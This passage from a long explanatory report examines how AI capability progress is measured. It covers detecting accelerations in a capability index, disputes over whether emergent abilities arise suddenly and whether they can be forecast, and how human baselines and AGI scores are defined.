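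With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When all models accelerated, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

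The false alarms are a bigger problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there were a 10% chance that progress had doubled in pace, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. The researchers recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

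The margins of error in the real index also suggest that a doubling in the rate of progress would be hard to confirm within three months. If the frontier's growth rose from 14 to 28 points a year, it would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. Claude Fable 5's score has a margin of about 3 points in either direction, so a single unusually strong or overrated model could look much like a doubling. After six months the difference would be 7 points, which would be harder to attribute to one such model.

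Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores and found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This was just under their threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the largest change in the record. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false alarms.

The simulations also assume that the S-curve is correct, so they cannot test whether the scale is bent. They also assume one sudden break, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real acceleration might be more gradual, which would need a different method.

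Anthropic uses a test of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes about its models. It tracks progress with its own capability index and asks whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration. The test requires the acceleration to be sustained because a single strong model can produce a steep slope for a few months, and to be caused by AI because progress can speed up for other reasons. By Epoch AI's estimate, the rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024, most likely because human researchers found a better way to train models.

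An index cannot establish the cause. Anthropic would need evidence about its own research, such as how much of the work AI systems did and how much longer the same results would have taken without them. A company can collect such evidence more easily than outsiders can, but it has a stake in the answer because crossing the threshold could oblige it to take costly precautions.

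## Do new skills appear suddenly, and can their arrival be forecast?

An emergent skill is one that smaller or earlier models lacked and that their scores did not predict. A capability index combines many tests, so it can rise steadily while models go from never completing one kind of task to completing it reliably. Such a change matters most when the task is dangerous, because a laboratory that does not anticipate the change has no time to prepare.

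### How the dispute began

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured size by training computation and by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. Scores for an emergent ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, counts 137 such abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper.

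One example of a sudden jump in scores comes from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply above chance at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters.

The jump looks different when the task changes slightly. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The big rise here comes after 13 billion parameters, but that is also where the gap between models is widest, since the last model is 13 times as large as the one before it. Three points are too few to show how steep the curve is inside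 that gap.

A second case shows that a larger model can succeed on a test where a smaller one scored at chance. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 could not beat guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

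Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of these cliffs. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

share of answers with no mistakes = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with no mistakes |
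|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and again from 0.80 to 0.90, the model makes one fewer mistake each time, but the exact-match rate rises by 8 points in the first step and 24 in the second. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula still produces curves like the published ones. The S-curve has a similar effect on percentage scores for a whole benchmark.

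A small test makes the jump look more sudden. At p = 0.5, the model answers about one question in 1,000 perfectly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they used more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two of the 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed sudden jumps. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option is the model's first choice.

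Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that exact matching can hide gradual improvement, but thought this didn't fully explain the sudden jumps, which also appear on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. It's also reasonable to care about whole answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run.

The objection is most useful to a forecaster. If p, the probability of getting each token right, rises predictably, then the sudden jump in whole-answer accuracy is predictable too. A model gets half of its ten-token answers right when p reaches 0.933, and half of its 100-token answers right when p reaches 0.993. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents the objection as a claim about predictability, not a ban on strict metrics.

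The models in both papers are now several generations old, but the dispute continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Since 2023, researchers have turned to a different kind of evidence, looking for abrupt changes under continuous measures and inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, accepts the objection but still reports discontinuous behaviour.

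### Thresholds in training loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it falls smoothly as compute grows. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 tests.

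On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), a similar Chinese exam set, GSM8K (school maths problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Models with the same loss had about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model that trains for longer can reach that loss and start improving before a large one does.

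Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy on the two exam sets with continuous measures, but the probability that a model assigned to the correct option still turned upwards at the threshold.

The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, improved even before the threshold. But it can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, even though neither does better than chance at identifying the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's sudden jumps in performance disappear, so that part of their evidence is weaker than it seems.

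Du and colleagues proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This handles small, well-trained models better than a definition based on size. But it doesn't help much with forecasting, because nobody knows the loss threshold for a new skill until some model has crossed it.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. More generally, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Rival laboratories use different data, so an outsider cannot put their models on one loss scale to infer which skills each should have.

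### Luck in the training run

Most graphs of emergence show one training run per model size. A run's result also depends on its random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

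At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the task and those that could not, with few in between. By choosing which random seeds to plot, the researchers could show either a gradual rise or a sudden jump in performance from the same kind of experiment. The average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success.

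Suppose, as an invented example, that a small, a medium and a large model have a 20%, 60% and 95% chance, respectively, of learning a skill. If a developer trains one of each, the skill first appears in the small model 20% of the time, in the medium model 48% of the time and in the large model 30% of the time. With only one run per size, the observed "threshold" therefore varies by chance even though the underlying odds stay the same.

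Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. They also found one real threshold, a minimum number of layers below which no model could generalise to longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models reached that minimum, although most runs at that size still failed.

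Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer, and continued training them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or above.

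Most of the gap between the groups reflects format rather than knowledge, because the models near 0% failed to answer with a valid option. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the multiple-choice format also drives the jumps on MMLU generally. That would make the loss threshold less interesting, but format is probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues found that scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format rose smoothly from the start, and GSM8K, which had the same threshold as MMLU, is not multiple choice.

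### What changes inside the model

The clearest account of a mechanism is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026). It studied the Pythia models, which are small open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

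In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and should continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Probability is continuous, so strict scoring did not create this jump.

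When a language model predicts the next token, each of its many attention heads gives its own set of weights to the earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy.

Timing alone does not establish a cause, so Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the last checkpoint that could not, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. The same happened in three other tasks, including one in which the model has to identify which person in a sentence receives an action.

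The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the right attention pattern, but the model hadn't learned the pattern itself, which is hard to learn when only a few tokens in a long text are relevant. Experiments on an artificial task support this. The models' loss normally stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, but when the researchers nudged attention towards the correct pattern, the models learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

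This is good evidence that some skills arrive abruptly. But these skills are very simple, and the largest Pythia model in the study is tiny by current standards. A skill such as finding a software vulnerability presumably depends on many patterns, among other things. If its parts arrive at different times, the whole skill may develop gradually, or it may appear only once the last part is in place.

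Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a network develops a new, simpler internal way of representing a problem. In their view, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Changes in attention patterns are closer to the evidence they ask for than any benchmark result, although a pattern for copying a token is a modest example.

### Skills that appear after pretraining

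A skill can also appear without a new pretraining run, when someone finds a better way to use a model. For example, chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, this beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters. An evaluator who tested such a model before the technique was known would have underestimated its ability on these problems.

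Such thresholds can move as methods improve. One early study found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on selected examples) on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Wei and colleagues report that other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture.

Reinforcement learning, one of the changes behind the reasoning models of 2024, also happens after pretraining. It is unclear how often it creates a new skill rather than making a rare success common. In its simplest form, it can reward a correct result only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts may therefore be much closer to solving it reliably than a model that never does, though both would normally score 0%.

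Forecasts based on pretraining loss don't account for training done after pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different skills if one developer has done much more of this later training.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Forecasting is easiest once a skill has started to appear. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple curve to results on 12 benchmarks:

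−ln(score) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were wrong by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. But they fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore applies only after a skill has begun to appear.

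Even when models score above chance, performance scales differently across tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that it scales reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. On some tasks performance falls as models grow, and on others it falls before it improves.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast a skill while every available model was still guessing. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task brings the threshold forward, so that weaker models begin to succeed. More examples bring it further forward. They describe the scores with

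score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the skill appears and A is the steepness of the rise afterwards. E is the threshold, the loss at which the score starts to rise. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and fitted a curve relating E to that number. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

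They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the real one. On MMLU, the method could predict a threshold at up to 4.3 times the compute of the models it was fitted to. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on a commonsense test and a grammar test.

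These results are encouraging, but the larger models already existed, so this was a test on known outcomes. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also reflect a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's Llama 2 models, a gap of 0.15 corresponded to a model more than four times as large.

That forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of them, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this because no larger Llama 2 model existed. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or exposes an ability already there.

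Patel, Reddy and colleagues take a newer approach in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026). They start from the idea that a model may fail to solve a problem but still assign high probability to each step of an expert's solution, given the earlier steps. They feed the solution to the model and record, at every token, the probability of the expert's choice, its rank among the alternatives and the model's uncertainty. They combine 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics.

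They used a weighted combination of these proxy metrics to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks in maths, science, programming and general knowledge. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, the average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was only 0.36, which fits the view that loss is a poor guide across models with different training data. No single proxy metric did nearly as well as the combination.

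Patel and colleagues' other result matters more for forecasting. They extrapolated accuracy from early checkpoints to models with 18 times as much compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. They have not shown that the method can predict when a skill that no model has will appear. The method also needs the candidate model's full token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for commercial models. In addition, it needs solutions written by human experts or strong models, though not all of these have to be correct.

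### Forecasting during training

A laboratory could instead watch for early signs of a new skill while a model trains. Howe's single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), does this for induction circuits, which let a model continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The circuit requires an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first.

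Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm was raised when the previous-token head passed a fixed strength. The timing of the alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of induction. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training before induction appeared.

A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it detected the skill while it was arriving. Correlation alone is therefore a poor way to judge a forecast. Arrival times also varied only modestly, and a guess at the middle of the range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The forecasts based on the head had a typical margin of 150 steps either way and covered all 15 runs that Howe had held back.

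To check for false alarms, Howe made models that could not learn induction, either by removing repetition from the language or by giving the model a single layer. The alarm stayed silent in these models. Howe then tried to trigger a false alarm with a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for its own sake. The head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms.

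A combined rule, which Howe had fixed in advance, also required the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour. It gave no false alarms in either language. Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%.

The warning time depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the warning time. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, in which the skill arrives at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted arrival is about step 5,950. This rule held for all five runs in a new test with a different learning rate.

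Howe ran the replications in the preprint. Forecasts with rules fixed beforehand succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The head also formed before the skill in the public Pythia models and in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models, but this confirms only the order of events. The Pythia models Howe examined all gained induction at about the same point in training, so they cannot be used to test whether the method predicts differences between runs. A test by another group, on a different skill, would provide much stronger evidence.

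Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. Induction has a known precursor, unlike most worrying skills. A frontier laboratory also trains each model once, so it has no similar runs for calibration and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. A warning 15% before the skill arrives could help a laboratory decide whether to pause a training run, but a government could learn nothing from it about next year's models.

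### What a tracker can record

Outsiders can rarely see inside frontier models or train variants of them, but they can keep better records of the tests they run, starting with success rates too low to count as a pass. A table that rounds 0.04% and 0.16% to zero hides a possible fourfold improvement. The records should also include the counts behind these rates, which may rest on a handful of solved problems. For tasks with several stages, recording how many the model completed can show progress before the first full success.

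Low rates require many attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail eight attempts out of eight about one time in 20, so eight straight failures don't prove that a model lacks a skill. Krajewski and colleagues found that pass rates on coding tests follow a regular curve as the number of attempts grows, so results from many attempts by a weak model may help predict how a stronger one will do with few.

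Giving a model many attempts at a question is informative only if the model cannot succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

Evaluators should put the same effort into elicitation for each model, using the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget. Otherwise a skill may seem to arrive with a new model when it came from a better prompt. If a new technique brings out a skill, evaluators should also try it on older models. If it works on them, the skill was available earlier than the record suggests, and other existing models may have it too.

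The list of skills should be written before the test. Anyone who searches 200 tests after a release will find some on which scores jumped, and a few of those jumps will be noise. Each entry should state the task, the success rate that counts as arrival and the number of attempts. An absolute success rate works better than a relative one. Howe twice defined arrival as half of a run's own maximum, and the definition failed both times because of outliers.

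The best candidates for the list are tasks that no current model can do, since those skills could still emerge. If the next model fails one of these tasks, the task should stay on the list, even for later models of the same size. The failure may have been due to an unlucky random seed, and another training run with the same settings but a different seed might have produced the skill.

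## What counts as human level, and how far from it are current systems?

Judging how far models are from human level requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A list of tasks that no model can do is not enough, because most people would fail many of those tasks too.

### Which people, and under what conditions

ARC-AGI-2, the second of the ARC benchmarks, has one of the better-documented human baselines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from a wide range of occupations. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The results support several figures for human performance.

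| What the figure counts | Human performance |
|---|---|
| Average test-taker, as ARC Prize lists it | 60% |
| Successful attempts, including those on puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped | 62% |
| Successful attempts after the selection of puzzles | 66% |
| Average success rate per puzzle after the selection | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A model that scored 70% would be 10 points above the average test-taker and 30 points below the panel as a whole. The panel's score is 100% because ARC Prize dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people could solve. That is also a combined score, not any one person's. If five people each solved 60% of the puzzles independently, about 99% of the puzzles would be solved by at least one of them. A panel's score is therefore more like the score of a model that gets several attempts at each puzzle and keeps any success.

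The same problem affected the older ARC-AGI-1. Online workers averaged 77% on it, while a panel of people reached 98%. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 88%, so whether it reached human level depends on which figure is used. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on that benchmark, warns that the average could change with higher pay for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample. In its view, whether any person can solve a puzzle is a more durable measure than the average score.

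On GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, the human score depends even more on who takes the test. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field scored 81%, while people with equivalent training in another field scored 22%. OpenAI recruited a second group of PhD-level experts, who scored 70%. A model that scored 75% would therefore be above the second group of experts and below the first.

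The 22% is lower than the 25% expected from random guessing because of how the questions were selected. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond set keeps questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If three non-experts answer each question, for example, this rule limits their average to 33%. Applied strictly, it would also give the experts 100%, so either the rule had exceptions or the 81% includes other answers.

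On the full set of 448 questions, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, even though the non-experts had web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Selecting the Diamond set nearly doubled the gap between the groups, from 31 points to 59.

A human baseline also depends on which tools people can use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent that matches them may be well ahead of people who work without AI. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but this would be expected even if the agent and the people were equally good and their scores varied equally. The better of two people would then beat the agent's average of three runs on about 70% of tasks.

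*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, sets a much higher bar. It recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their tasks and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt, so a model that falls short of it might still beat most researchers. The experts had the same AI coding assistant and computing budget as the models but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which is a good way to isolate the skill being tested.

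### What reviews of human baselines have found

Researchers have long used "human performance" to mean quite different things. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists the average score of several judges, their majority vote, the agreement between the people who labelled the data, and the score of the researchers who created the test.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that language models had surpassed people at understanding language, but the evidence was also too poor to show that they hadn't. A 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others reached a similar conclusion about human baselines more generally. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues summarise the review's criticisms in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They include small or convenience samples, different questions for people and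 models, and missing margins of error.

Some widely used human baselines are based on very few people. The human score of 40% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from one computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics. The human score on VPCT, a visual puzzle test, comes from three volunteers.

Better reporting of human baselines would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to describe how they recruited human participants, how well the participants did and how the participants' test differed from the model's. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to justify the reference point they use instead.

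Romero and colleagues propose replacing the many local baselines with the population of the whole world. They start from questions with known human success rates, such as those in PISA, an international school test. A language model receives a question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test, then estimates what share p of the world's population would succeed. The question's level is

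level = −log(p) / log(B)

With B = 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. The researchers estimated B separately for each ability. On these scales, current AI systems are further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

The researchers checked the method by using a subgroup's results to estimate the full sample's, and the best version made only small errors. But nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the language model's estimate of how the world population would score, based on the full sample, has not been checked.

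### The AGI Score

The simplest way to state a system's distance from a human baseline is as a percentage of human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides this into ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

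| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it. In a sample task, the model has to recall a grocery list the user mentioned earlier. Both models scored zero on storage and on avoiding made-up answers, which counts towards memory retrieval.

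*A Definition of AGI* describes the tasks and gives examples but does not provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the score from saturation, though two assessors could reach different totals.

The 100% level is also set by definition and may not match what real adults would score. The sample questions cover calculus and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so many well-educated adults would probably lose a few points. If so, GPT-5 is somewhat less than 43 points behind a typical well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists the AGI Score among existing efforts that lack a robust comparison with human performance.

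*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes rules for judging claims about AGI, argues that fixing the ten abilities beforehand is useful because it prevents a developer from passing by excelling at a favourable few. But it points out that the definition leaves open whether a system that acts only when prompted would qualify.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from the two combined. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

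### Penalising the weakest abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this objection mathematical. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, but human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. Fourati therefore uses the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

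Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, from 0 to 1, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down even further. For two abilities with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the three results are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18.

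Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for the ten abilities. (Fourati has 58% for GPT-5 where Hendrycks and colleagues have 57%.)

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. These results depend heavily on that arbitrary choice. With the rounded scores from the previous section, using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 39%, and its average over the range from 23% to 36%. No test can distinguish a memory at a millionth of human level from one at a hundredth, so the figure of 24% is far less precise than it looks.

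The measure also reacts very strongly to small changes near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. Fourati presents this sensitivity as a strength, because fixing a bottleneck can improve the whole system. But whether memory is a bottleneck depends on the task. A system that retains nothing from one day to the next can still solve a maths problem, but it would do badly at a job that depends on remembering earlier work.

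Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% in two versions, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match, and Fourati compares each model on a different test.

Both measures reach 100% only when every ability does, because no ability can count for more than 100%. They differ in how much credit they give an unfinished system, which matters for anyone using the score to estimate how much work remains.

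### A place in the human distribution

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's framework, which compares AI systems with individual people instead of using a percentage of human level. It covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

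An evaluator would give the AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the evaluator would then calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

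Percentiles are the most meaningful of the three methods because they compare a system with real people. But a percentile doesn't show how large the gap in scores is. Suppose the average person scores 50 on two tasks and a system scores 40 on both. If people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 on one task and 20 on the other, the system is at about the 2nd percentile on the first and the 31st on the second. A percentile also stops rising once a system outscores everyone in the sample.

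The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one of a real system. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests leave large gaps, especially in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on 1 June.

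### People on the same scale as AI models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has tried to measure how far current systems are from human level using existing data. It added groups of people to the table behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treated each group as another model.

Its first attempt, which used a single scale, put average humans above domain experts. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. The index infers difficulty from AI scores, so average humans got a lot of credit for tests that almost anyone does well on.

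The lab then removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones, and the groups ranked in the expected order. On that scale, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists (such as people with a PhD in another field) in early 2024, and domain experts in 2025. Even on the same tests, the date at which AI "reached human level" therefore varies by about three years depending on which people it is compared with.

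The lab's next version, from September 2026, is the four-axis index mentioned earlier, and it includes nine human groups.

| Skill | Tests that define it | Position of the best AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
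| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unclear, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

The best model leads experts by a wide margin on science tests. It scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, where experts scored 81%, and 81% on a chemistry test where experts scored 43%. The lab cautions that these tests reward broad memory more than the ability to do research. Its results support this, since even models from 2023 scored above every human group on memory.

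The other two comparisons rest on much less evidence. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the average model or human group has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the statistical program gave different answers, so the lab had to add two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, with similar rules for other groups.

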